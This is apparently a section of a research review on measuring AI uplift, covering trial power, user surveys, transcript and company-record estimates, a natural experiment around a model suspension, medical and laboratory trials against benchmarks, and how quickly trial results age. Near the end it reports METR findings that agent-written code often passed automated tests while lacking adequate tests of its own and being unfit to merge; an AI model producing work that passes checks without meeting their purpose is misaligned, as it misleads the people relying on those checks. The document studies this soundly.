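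Stricter significance thresholds lower the risk of false positives, but they also reduce power. Moving from 5% to 0.5% raises the sample needed by about 70%, so detecting a doubling in the biology trial would take about 540 people per arm instead of 317. If a team adopts the stricter threshold without recruiting more people, its significant results will also be more exaggerated. In the example with a true gap of 2.6 points, the smallest significant gap rises from 8.6 points to about 12. Kelly and colleagues would accept a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

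The remaining option is to combine trials. Four trials the size of the biology one would together have about 306 people per arm, nearly enough to detect a doubling. Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to report averages, standard deviations, group sizes and exact p-values so that others can do this, and to share data on individual participants. But if teams publish mainly their significant results, the combined estimate will be exaggerated too, so it mattered that Cui and colleagues included Accenture's abandoned trial. The four trials would also have to test similar tasks and models, which is difficult if teams run them one after another.

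## Surveys, usage logs and natural experiments

Trials large enough to detect modest effects are expensive, and people who use AI every day are increasingly reluctant to join a control group. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence from real users without assigning them to groups. They have surveyed users, estimated time savings from logs, compared output before and after people adopted AI, and studied outside events that changed who had access. These methods still need an estimate of what would have happened without the AI, which comes from the user's own guess, a language model's guess, or people who went without AI for reasons other than random assignment.

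### What users report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of these questions, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

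METR's first trial was running in March 2025, and its developers were slower with AI while believing they were faster. The survey's respondents were different people doing different work, so 1.3 could still be right for them, but the survey has no measurement to check it against.

METR gives several reasons to think the answers are too high. Its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, although they may have overcorrected or had different work. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public output from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Finally, answers to a question about the time the work would have taken should have roughly matched answers to one about the share of its value, but they didn't.

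Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and other respondents came from its staff's professional networks. People with strong views on AI may be more likely to answer, and emailing more people wouldn't change that.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. That is consistent with a large gain, but nobody had to pay, and an employer usually gets most of the benefit of an employee's extra output. METR suggests making the question real by taking AI away from respondents for a month with some probability, which would turn part of the survey into something close to a trial.

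### Why time saved overstates the gain

AI changes which tasks people choose to do, which economists call substitution. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who has eight hours a day and needs one hour to write a document or a pull request. Without AI, she writes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and she writes four documents and eight pull requests. We can calculate her uplift from either list of tasks:

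uplift on the old tasks = 8 hours ÷ 6 hours ≈ 1.33

uplift on the new tasks = 12 hours ÷ 8 hours = 1.5

The first figure is too low because it ignores her option to do more of what AI has made cheap. The second is too high because she would never have written eight pull requests without AI. The gain in value lies in between. If, for example, the value of her day is the square root of documents × pull requests, then

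uplift in value = √(4 × 8) ÷ √(4 × 4) ≈ 1.41

The gap widens as AI improves. If a pull request took five hours before AI and takes one hour with it, the three figures become 1.67, 2.24 and 3. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that someone does only because AI has made it quicker.

This ordering assumes that people know where AI helps them and spend their time accordingly. If they are wrong, they may shift towards tasks where AI saves little, and the order can reverse. The problem also affects trials that use people's own tasks. METR's participants, for example, probably chose theirs with AI partly in mind.

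### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Transcripts record what people did with an AI, so researchers don't have to rely on users' memories. METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff, recorded in January 2026. It measured time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message, counting each window once even if several sessions were running. To estimate time without AI, it had GPT-5 read a condensed version of each session and judge how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded.

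time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time with AI

The factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. METR calls it a soft upper bound on their real gain, partly because the judge tended to overestimate. METR checked the judge against only 34 human estimates. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and usually higher. When several staff members estimated their own savings for a few days, all gave lower figures than the judge.

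The speedup factor also applies only to hours spent with the agent. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and spends another four in meetings does 16 + 4 = 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours, an overall speedup of 2.5 times rather than 4.

Substitution, where people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, reduces the estimated speedup further. One staff member reviewed eight of their pull requests and said 3.5 of them would not have existed without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken without AI. Suppose this person did ten hours' worth of work in two hours, a speedup of 5. If the extra pull requests were worth nothing, only 5.3 of the ten hours would count, and the speedup would be 5.3 ÷ 2 ≈ 2.7. They were probably worth something, so the real speedup would be between 2.7 and 5, even if the judge estimated the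 time perfectly.

In the transcripts, the person with the highest factor had more than two main agents running at once on average, while the others had between one and one and a half. METR's trials had people do one task at a time, so they may understate how much AI helps people who work this way.

Epoch AI adapted the method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three models estimated how long each of 7,524 merged pull requests would have taken by hand. Among 41 core contributors, the share of working days on which a contributor's output would have taken at least 24 hours by hand rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. The models ranked the pull requests almost identically, but for the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single estimate, though it could be too steep if newer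 code is longer for the same job and the models mistake length for effort.

Estimates for the whole economy have the same weakness. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) used conversations with Claude to estimate that it raises productivity by about 17%. They combined an 80% time saving with the 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, for which people regularly used Claude. METR objects that a fivefold speed-up on the paragraphs people ask Claude to translate doesn't mean a fivefold speed-up on everything translators do.

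### Company records before and after adoption

Company records include the work people do without AI. Researchers usually analyse these records with difference-in-differences, which takes the change in an outcome among people who adopted AI and subtracts the change over the same period among people who didn't. If adopters go from 10 to 13 pull requests a month and the others go from 10 to 11, the estimated effect is 2 pull requests a month. This estimate is right only if the adopters would also have gained 1 without AI.

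Chen and Stratton applied this to 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, project tasks and calendar entries. After firms adopted coding agents, developers wrote 30% more lines of code and completed 23% more pull requests. Firms finished only slightly more project tasks, and the data rule out a gain above 12%. The tasks hadn't become longer either, judging by a model's predictions of how long each would take. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to a bottleneck in code review.

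Chen and Stratton's estimate assumes that early adopters would otherwise have developed like firms that adopted late or never. They argue that the timing depended largely on how long firms' security and legal checks took, which has little to do with growth. This is plausible, but the timing was not randomly assigned.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Early adopters were ahead of their colleagues by nearly two standard deviations before they used AI, so a simple comparison would have attributed their existing lead to AI. The study instead compared each developer with their own past. Output rose about 12% when someone started using AI and kept growing with use. After ten months the company came close to its target, and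 the load on each reviewer had doubled too.

Everyone at this company knew that management was counting pull requests, which gave developers a reason to produce more. The new ones were larger and included more features and bug fixes, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting up their work. But they chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, and He and colleagues say they can't determine the exact size of the effect.

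For the Microsoft rollout, Savelieva's team built an artificial comparison group from engineers who had never used either coding agent. It divided them into ten groups and combined the groups' output to track that of the adopters over the previous 15 months. The 24% gain in merged pull requests is relative to this comparison group (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). As a check, the team repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found a change of −1.1% (−10.6% to +8.6%), so the method doesn't seem to produce gains by itself. The check can't rule out that adopters had busier projects in January.

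Another of the team's results shows how much the choice of tasks might matter. Engineers merged 25% more pull requests in weeks when they used GitHub's agent than in weeks without an agent, but only 11% more with Claude Code, even though public comparisons at the time generally favoured Claude Code. The team suggests that engineers gave the two tools different work, or that GitHub's agent suited Microsoft better, since Microsoft owns GitHub and sells the agent. If the kind of work can make one agent look twice as useful as another, it can also distort the comparison between using an agent and not using one.

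Comparison groups also include people whose AI use isn't recorded. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by matching each of their GitHub users with a similar user from the same week a year earlier. The differences they found could also reflect other changes during that year, so they ran the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI. They also compared their results for code completion with the Copilot trials at three companies. Using every generation of tools raised the number of saved code changes by about 180%, but software releases by only 30%.

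### Outside events that change access

A natural experiment can remove the selection effect if an event changes who has AI for reasons unrelated to their work. It can also be used to study whole firms, which researchers can rarely randomize. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 large companies that already kept their code on GitHub. These companies reviewed their GitHub contracts on schedules fixed before Copilot existed, and a review was a convenient time to add it. Companies with earlier reviews therefore tended to adopt Copilot earlier, for a reason unrelated to their hiring plans.

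A year after a review, monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower than at companies still awaiting one. After adjusting for the many companies whose reviews didn't lead them to adopt Copilot, Raymond and Dillon estimate that it cut quarterly technical hiring by 29% at those whose reviews did. They detected no change in the total number of technical staff. Early adopters had been hiring more before Copilot's launch, so simply comparing them with other companies could have hidden the decline.

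This approach assumes that reviews affected hiring only through Copilot. The reviews had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot was available, or on hiring of staff such as accountants afterwards, which makes the assumption more credible. Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, though a fall in hiring isn't obviously a favorable result for the company.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

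A US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after its release. Most of its users moved to the older Opus 4.8, which had scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

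In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). The developers did not choose to lose the model, and to bias the result, another cause would have had to affect only Fable 5's users on the same dates.

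The weakness is the outcome. During the suspension, these developers still merged about 92% of their pull requests within a week, so Fable 5 could have added at most about 8 points. The top of the interval would mean that it rescued more than half of the pull requests that would otherwise have stayed unmerged:

4.3 ÷ 8.2 ≈ 52%

In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore mostly shows that the author considered the work finished. If Fable 5 had halved the time each pull request took, the merge rate could have stayed the same.

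Hua tried outcomes that had more room to change. The share of pull requests merged within an hour started at about 75%, and its estimated change was 0.0 points (−5.8 to +5.8). The 297 developers opened about as many pull requests per day during the suspension as before or after it, which makes a large effect on their output less likely, but there was no reliable control group for this count. In five other model upgrades, developers who switched had a merge rate 0.9 points lower afterwards (−1.9 to +0.2). Those developers chose to switch, so this is an ordinary before-and-after comparison.

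The check on the control group was also only partly reassuring. Nobody in either group had Fable 5 before its release or during its suspension, so the gap between the groups should have been the same in both periods. It differed by 2.6 points, which could easily be chance but is larger than the effect Hua was trying to measure.

Developers also had little exposure to the model. They had used it for three days before the suspension, and afterwards they named it in only 27% of their pull requests. Anthropic let subscribers use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until July 7, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean they saw no benefit. Hua could identify the model only when a pull request's description named it, as about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests did. However, an analysis of all the developers' pull requests gave a similar result.

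Hua suspects the older model could already do most of the jobs that developers hand to agents. This would explain the high merge rates and is compatible with the 1.8-fold speed-up in METR's pilot, which used one demanding task. The study shows that losing Fable 5 had little effect on whether routine pull requests got merged. The title overstates this result, and Hua acknowledges that measuring time saved would take a randomized trial.

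### What could stand in for a trial

| Evidence | Could replace a trial for | Could not replace one for |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Finding out where people use AI and whether they feel it helps more than last year | The size of the gain |
| Transcripts | A rough ceiling on time saved, and how people work with agents | The value of the extra work, or work done without the agent |
| Company records | Large changes in output over months, and where work piles up | Separating a modest effect of AI from people's reasons for adopting it |
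| Natural experiments | The effect of access when its timing is outside users' control, including on whole firms | Any question for which no suitable event occurred, or whose outcome nobody recorded |

A company can use its own records to find out whether coding agents are producing more code than its reviewers can handle. But if it wants to know whether an agent saves 10% or 30% of an engineer's time, surveys, usage logs and natural experiments each have a bias that could be as large as the difference. All three also need existing users, so they provide little evidence about whether a novice could do laboratory work that novices don't yet attempt.

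A small trial could help correct estimates from surveys and usage logs. If transcripts suggested a fourfold time saving and a trial with the same people measured a twofold one, a company could halve its estimates for thousands of other employees, at least until the model or their habits changed. METR proposes checking its transcript method against a trial like this. For surveys, it knows of only one study that both asked people how much AI had sped them up and measured the effect, its own trial with 16 developers.

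## How often trials contradicted benchmarks

There is no agreed figure for how often randomized trials contradict benchmarks. One reason is that benchmark scores rarely come with predictions about how a model will affect the people who use it. A developer who reports that a model solves half the problems in a coding test hasn't claimed that programmers will work faster with it, so a later trial can only contradict what readers took the score to mean. Surprising trials also attract more attention than expected ones, so a list of well-known cases would overstate how often contradictions occur.

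Inconsistent definitions of "uplift" also make the contradictions hard to count. Kelly and colleagues point out that RAND uses the term for any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Safety Institute uses it for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between versions of a model. A reviewer would have to choose one definition before counting.

### The closest thing to a count

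*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to conduct and update a review of experiments on people working with generative AI. In October 2026 the review covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone. The same team's earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), found a shortfall of 0.23 standard deviations, mostly with older kinds of AI.

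Among the experiments that tested the AI alone, people gained a lot from using it when it was better at the task than they were, but not when they were better. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this pattern as exploratory. If it holds generally, comparing a model with unaided people on the same task is a fair guide to whether the model will help them. It is a poor guide to how much the model will help, since people with AI usually don't do as well as the better of the two would alone.

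The review doesn't compare trials with published benchmarks, and it includes only peer-reviewed papers in English, which leaves out preprints and technical reports. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

Two reviews in medicine address related questions. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 medical benchmarks, but compared kinds of benchmark with one another rather than with trials. Another review, cited in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), covered 4,609 clinical studies of language models and found only 19 randomized trials among those that used real-world data.

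### Medical chatbots and the public

The most informative trials test people and the model on the same material. Bean and colleagues did this in a preregistered study with 1,298 members of the public and three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that the models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of medical scenarios when researchers gave them the written case. Participants who described the problem to the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%.

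*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) attributes gaps like this to work done before a benchmark begins. The writer of a test case has already picked out the symptoms that matter and put them in medical terms, whereas a patient may leave out the decisive symptom or mention it last. Doctors get such details by taking a history. In a classic outpatient study, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients, so much of the diagnosis is already done when a benchmark supplies a finished history.

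### Doctors with GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors up to six difficult cases in an hour. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 couldn't have seen them in training. All the doctors could use their normal reference tools, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case they named up to three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the whole answer.

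The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (95% interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand, had a median score of 92%, an estimated 16 points above the doctors without it (95% interval 2 to 30).

All 22 surviving transcripts from the GPT-4 group show that the doctors used the tool. Goh and colleagues suggest that they prompted it less well than the researchers did, and 14 of the 50 had used ChatGPT at most once before. Others think that doctors stuck to their first impression or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial didn't test any of these explanations. The scoring may also have favoured the model. Much of the score came from writing down findings for and against each diagnosis. A model can list these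 quickly, but a doctor with ten minutes per case may skip the obvious ones.

GPT-4's 92% doesn't show that it could replace the doctors, because human clinicians had selected and summarised the facts of each case.

### Newer medical trials

Later trials have mostly found larger gains. The same group tested 92 doctors on decisions about treatment and care. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, doctors who had GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports that students named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time with AI and 32.4% without it. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, they were correct 85.3% of the time with AI and never without it.

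*From Tool to Teammate*, by Everett and colleagues, responded to the first GPT-4 trial. The team built a version of GPT-4 instructed to work through each case with the doctor. Doctors scored 85% with one form of this arrangement, 82% with another, and 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%.

Bentegeac and colleagues gave 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, complex cases with or without GPT-5's suggestions. Participants listed the correct diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time with GPT-5 and 37.2% without it, while GPT-5 alone did so 77.1% of the time. Those in the AI group also answered each case before seeing the suggestion, and were right only 25.4% of the time. A study that only compared their answers before and after the suggestion would have reported a gain of 32 points instead of 20. Perhaps doctors who know that help is coming try less hard on the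 first answer.

We can compare these trials by asking how much of the model's lead its users captured:

share of the lead captured = (people with AI − people alone) ÷ (AI alone − people alone)

| Trial | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 2 ÷ 16 | 13% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, better version | 10 ÷ 15 | 67% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, other version | 7 ÷ 15 | 47% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 20.3 ÷ 39.9 | 51% |

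These shares are rough. Even if the 16 points in the first row were exact, the share could be anything up to a half, given the interval for the doctors' gain. The control group in the nephrology trial also had no reference tools, which made it easier for AI to show a benefit.

### Eleven comparisons under one rule

To judge other trials in the same way, we can start from the simplest reading of a model's score, that people using the model should do about as well as the model does alone. If they do, the trial confirms the benchmark. If they do worse than the model, the effect is smaller than the benchmark suggested, and if they do better, it is larger. The trial reverses the benchmark if AI makes people worse than they would be without it at something the score suggested it would help with. The comparison is looser for the laboratory, coding and reproduction trials because the model's score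 comes from similar tasks, not the same ones.

| Trial | Model alone | People in the trial | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues, medical scenarios | 94.9% of conditions identified | Under 34.5% with AI | Smaller |
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 92% | 76% with AI, 74% without | Smaller |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, diagnosis | 90% | 85% or 82% with AI, 75% without | Slightly smaller |
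| Bentegeac and colleagues, kidney disease | 77.1% | 57.5% with AI, 37.2% without | Smaller |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work | Best model beat 94% of virologists on a written test | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without | Smaller |
| Zhang and colleagues, molecular biology questions | 49% (best model) | 25% with AI | Smaller |
| Zhang and colleagues, Humanity's Last Exam | 21% (best model) | 28% with AI | Larger |
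| Becker and colleagues, developers' own tasks | Agents completed 40% to 52% of issues in a coding benchmark | 19% more time with AI | Reversed |
| Noy and Zhang, office writing | Raw ChatGPT texts graded as highly as users' texts | 40% less time, 18% higher grades | Confirmed |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, brand question | GPT-4 tended to get it wrong | 19 points fewer correct answers with AI | Confirmed |
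| Nadgir and colleagues, reproducing papers | Agents solved nearly every benchmark task | Work took 2.1 times as long without AI | Confirmed |

The six "smaller" verdicts, out of eleven, cover very different results. The kidney doctors gained 20 points, while the laboratory novices showed no measurable gain on the main outcome, in a trial too small to rule out a doubling. METR's developer trial is the only one here in which AI seemed to make people perform worse although the model's benchmark scores suggested it would help.

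On the brand question, whether the trial contradicted benchmarks depends on the benchmark chosen. The consultants' worse results with GPT-4 contradict its strong results on general tests but match its failure on that question.

These proportions don't show how often trials contradict benchmarks in general, because the eleven comparisons aren't a random sample. Four are medical, and several are well known because their results were surprising. Persuasion trials are missing because they usually have no separate benchmark to contradict.

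### What forecasters expected

Unlike benchmarks, forecasts recorded before a trial explicitly predict something about people. Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect forecasts for its laboratory trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They asked the respondents what share of novices in each arm would finish all three core tasks.

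| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between the other two groups'. The trial's small size doesn't explain why the median forecast was so far off, since a 27% success rate would have meant about 21 participants finishing in the AI arm, and four did.

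Superforecasters predicted the success rates more accurately than virologists, though the difference is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists. The virologists' largest mistake was expecting unaided novices to do far better than they did. Their median forecasts imply that AI would raise success by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that AI would double it.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. They expected 7% of the AI arm to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said a fivefold uplift in a future trial would raise that chance to about 0.7%.

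The economists and machine learning experts who made predictions about METR's first developer trial also expected too much from AI. By contrast, forecasters have often underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise.

### Why the results differ

Benchmarks usually give a model a clear question and a prompt tuned by specialists, whereas participants in a trial have to supply both themselves. Training can help. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without it. But the consultants' short introduction to prompting didn't help them with the brand question.

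Users may not accept a model's answer even when it is right. In the nephrology trial, GPT-5 suggested the correct diagnosis in 178 cases that the doctors had first got wrong, and they corrected only 85 of them. When GPT-5 made an incorrect suggestion, the doctors switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only one of 69 cases. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, but deferring would have been bad advice for the consultants.

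Automatic tests also leave out standards that users care about. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two projects in the first developer trial. Its code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR reviewed 15 attempts by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing attempts had inadequate tests of their own, and three had formatting problems.

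METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix an attempt that had passed and 42 minutes to fix an average attempt. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours to do each task from scratch. If these estimates are right, even an average attempt would save time, so missing documentation and tests can't fully explain why the developers were slower. But the estimates are very rough, and they leave out the time a developer spends writing the prompt and finding out what is wrong.

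A larger comparison by METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with automated tests. Four maintainers of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. That estimate is adjusted for inconsistent reviewing, as the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written solutions that their projects had already merged. The agents had one attempt each, while a human contributor can revise after comments, so METR doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't meet the maintainers' standard.

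Laboratory work also takes manual skill, which a written benchmark can't test. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists Anthropic trials that are consistent with this. A laboratory trial with eight people found no evidence of uplift, while a trial outside the laboratory found an uplift of 2.53 times from Claude Opus 4. A trial with eight people could detect only a very large effect, so chance may explain some of the apparent disagreement between written tests and laboratory trials.

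### Benchmarks that understated the effect

Most benchmarks give a model one attempt at each question, whereas a person using AI can ask again, compare several models and look things up. This may be why novices with AI beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, though finding questions online may also have helped them. The average model in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 11% on that exam. On a test about human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41%, level with the average model and above the 31% that experts scored without AI.

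A test's answer format can also hide a model's ability. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) examined tests in which a health chatbot must choose one option for how urgently a patient needs care. When the models could answer in prose, three fifths of their answers were conditional plans, such as advice that depends on a blood sugar reading, and a third included a question that a real patient could have answered. Such tests may therefore underestimate how well a chatbot would do in conversation, but the study had no patients, so it did not measure this. Bean and colleagues' result suggests that real conversations have other problems.

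A benchmark can also saturate, as CORE-Bench did, and then its score can't show whether a newer agent saves users more time. Most benchmarks don't measure time, and much of the gain in the writing trial was time saved.

### What a fair count would need

The evidence so far suggests that when a model outperforms unaided people on a task, people usually do better with its help but still score lower than the model alone. It is unknown how often this gap is large enough to change a decision.

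A fair count would start from trials registered in advance, including those never published in a journal, so that surprising results weren't more likely to be included. Someone would have to write down what the benchmark implied before seeing each trial's outcome, ideally as a forecast with a range. The people in the trials would also need to resemble the population of interest, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants.

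The number of participants a trial needs to distinguish one verdict from another depends on the size of the model's lead. Goh and colleagues had only 50 doctors, but the upper end of their interval was 8 points, half of GPT-4's estimated 16-point lead, so "smaller" is a fairly safe verdict.

Each trial would also have to test the same version of the model alone, on the same tasks and with the same graders. For written work, this is the easiest requirement to meet, because the tasks and graders are already in place and running the model takes only a few hours. About one in eight experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' collection met it.

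## How fast trial results go out of date

A trial's result applies to the AI its participants used, and a stronger model is often available by the time researchers publish the result. Active Site's laboratory trial with 153 novices is a well-documented example, because the team has published the trial's dates and costs.

### The calendar of one trial

According to a METR post (2026) by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior researchers, four people focused on the trial for over a year. They had to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, get ethics approval and recruit participants before the eight weeks of sessions. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant.

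The sessions ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, and Hong and colleagues released their preprint six months later, on February 18, 2026. Righetti counted four new frontier models that launched during the trial. The AI arm got two of them, and the earlier one, GPT-5, arrived with only about two weeks left. The preprint therefore mostly described models that were available in June 2025.

AI companies work much faster than trials do. According to Righetti, they typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks and had ten business days of access before the model's release. The laboratory trial's 39 sessions alone would have taken almost four times as long.

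Other trials had similar delays. The lag in this table is the time from the middle of the fieldwork to the first public version of the results.

| Trial | Fieldwork | AI tested | First published | Strongest public model by then | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, web server | May to June 2022 | GitHub Copilot | February 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 8 |
| Bastani and colleagues, school mathematics | Autumn 2023 | GPT-4 | July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9 |
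| Becker and colleagues, developers' own tasks | February to June 2025 | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | July 2025 | Grok 4 | 3 |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, persuasion | December 2024 to May 2025 | GPT-4.5 and 18 others | July 2025 | Grok 4 | 4 |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work | June to August 2025 | o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and others | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 |
| METR, fixed research task | Between June and November 2026 | Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 | November 2026 | Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | Under 6 |

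Choosing the strongest model is partly a judgement. The entries for 2025 and early 2026 use METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The November 2026 entry lists the two models that led Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to Hong of Epoch.

Journal publication adds to the delay. The consultant trial took another two and a half years to go from working paper to journal. Some trials also use a model that is already old when they start. Shen and Tamkin's 2026 study of learning a coding library used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Other trials are planned well in advance. In *EEF launches three landmark studies*, the Education Endowment Foundation invites English schools to join randomized trials of AI tools, including Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, in spring and summer 2027. Google and Microsoft could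 replace the models behind those tools before the trials begin.

### Putting a number on the gap

If time horizons double every d months, then over a lag of L months they grow by a factor of

growth = 2^(L ÷ d)

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. For the laboratory trial's lag of seven months, that gives

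2^(7 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.8

At that rate, the best models at publication could do tasks nearly four times as long as the best models during the fieldwork. But progress was slower in earlier periods, for which ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives longer doubling times:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth over seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average to 2025 | 210 days | 2.0 times |
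| 2024 | 185 days | 2.2 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 3.0 times |
| METR's November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 3.8 times |

We can check the formula against measured horizons. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (tdo 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Opus 4.6, released six months later, had one of about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The horizon rose 5.3-fold, while the formula with a 3.6-month doubling time predicts a 3.2-fold rise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the rise could be anywhere from 2.3-fold to 29-fold. METR also revised its task set between the two measurements. The formula is therefore good enough for an order-of-magnitude estimate, but not much more.

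The growth rate seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in the doubling time would change the 3.8 to between 3.4 and 4.5.

A 3.8-fold rise is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that at an 80% success rate, the horizon extrapolated from METR's data is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon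 grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolated one. If that is typical, trials of everyday work go out of date more slowly than the formula suggests.

The formula doesn't measure uplift. A model that handles tasks 3.8 times as long doesn't make a novice 3.8 times as likely to keep cells alive, because the novice still has to do the pipetting. Uplift could also jump when a model stops making one particular mistake, even if its time horizon has barely changed.

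### What goes out of date and what lasts

The size of the effect goes out of date first. METR's original developers took 19% more time with AI than without it, and those who returned a few months later took 18% less, although selection makes the later figure unreliable.

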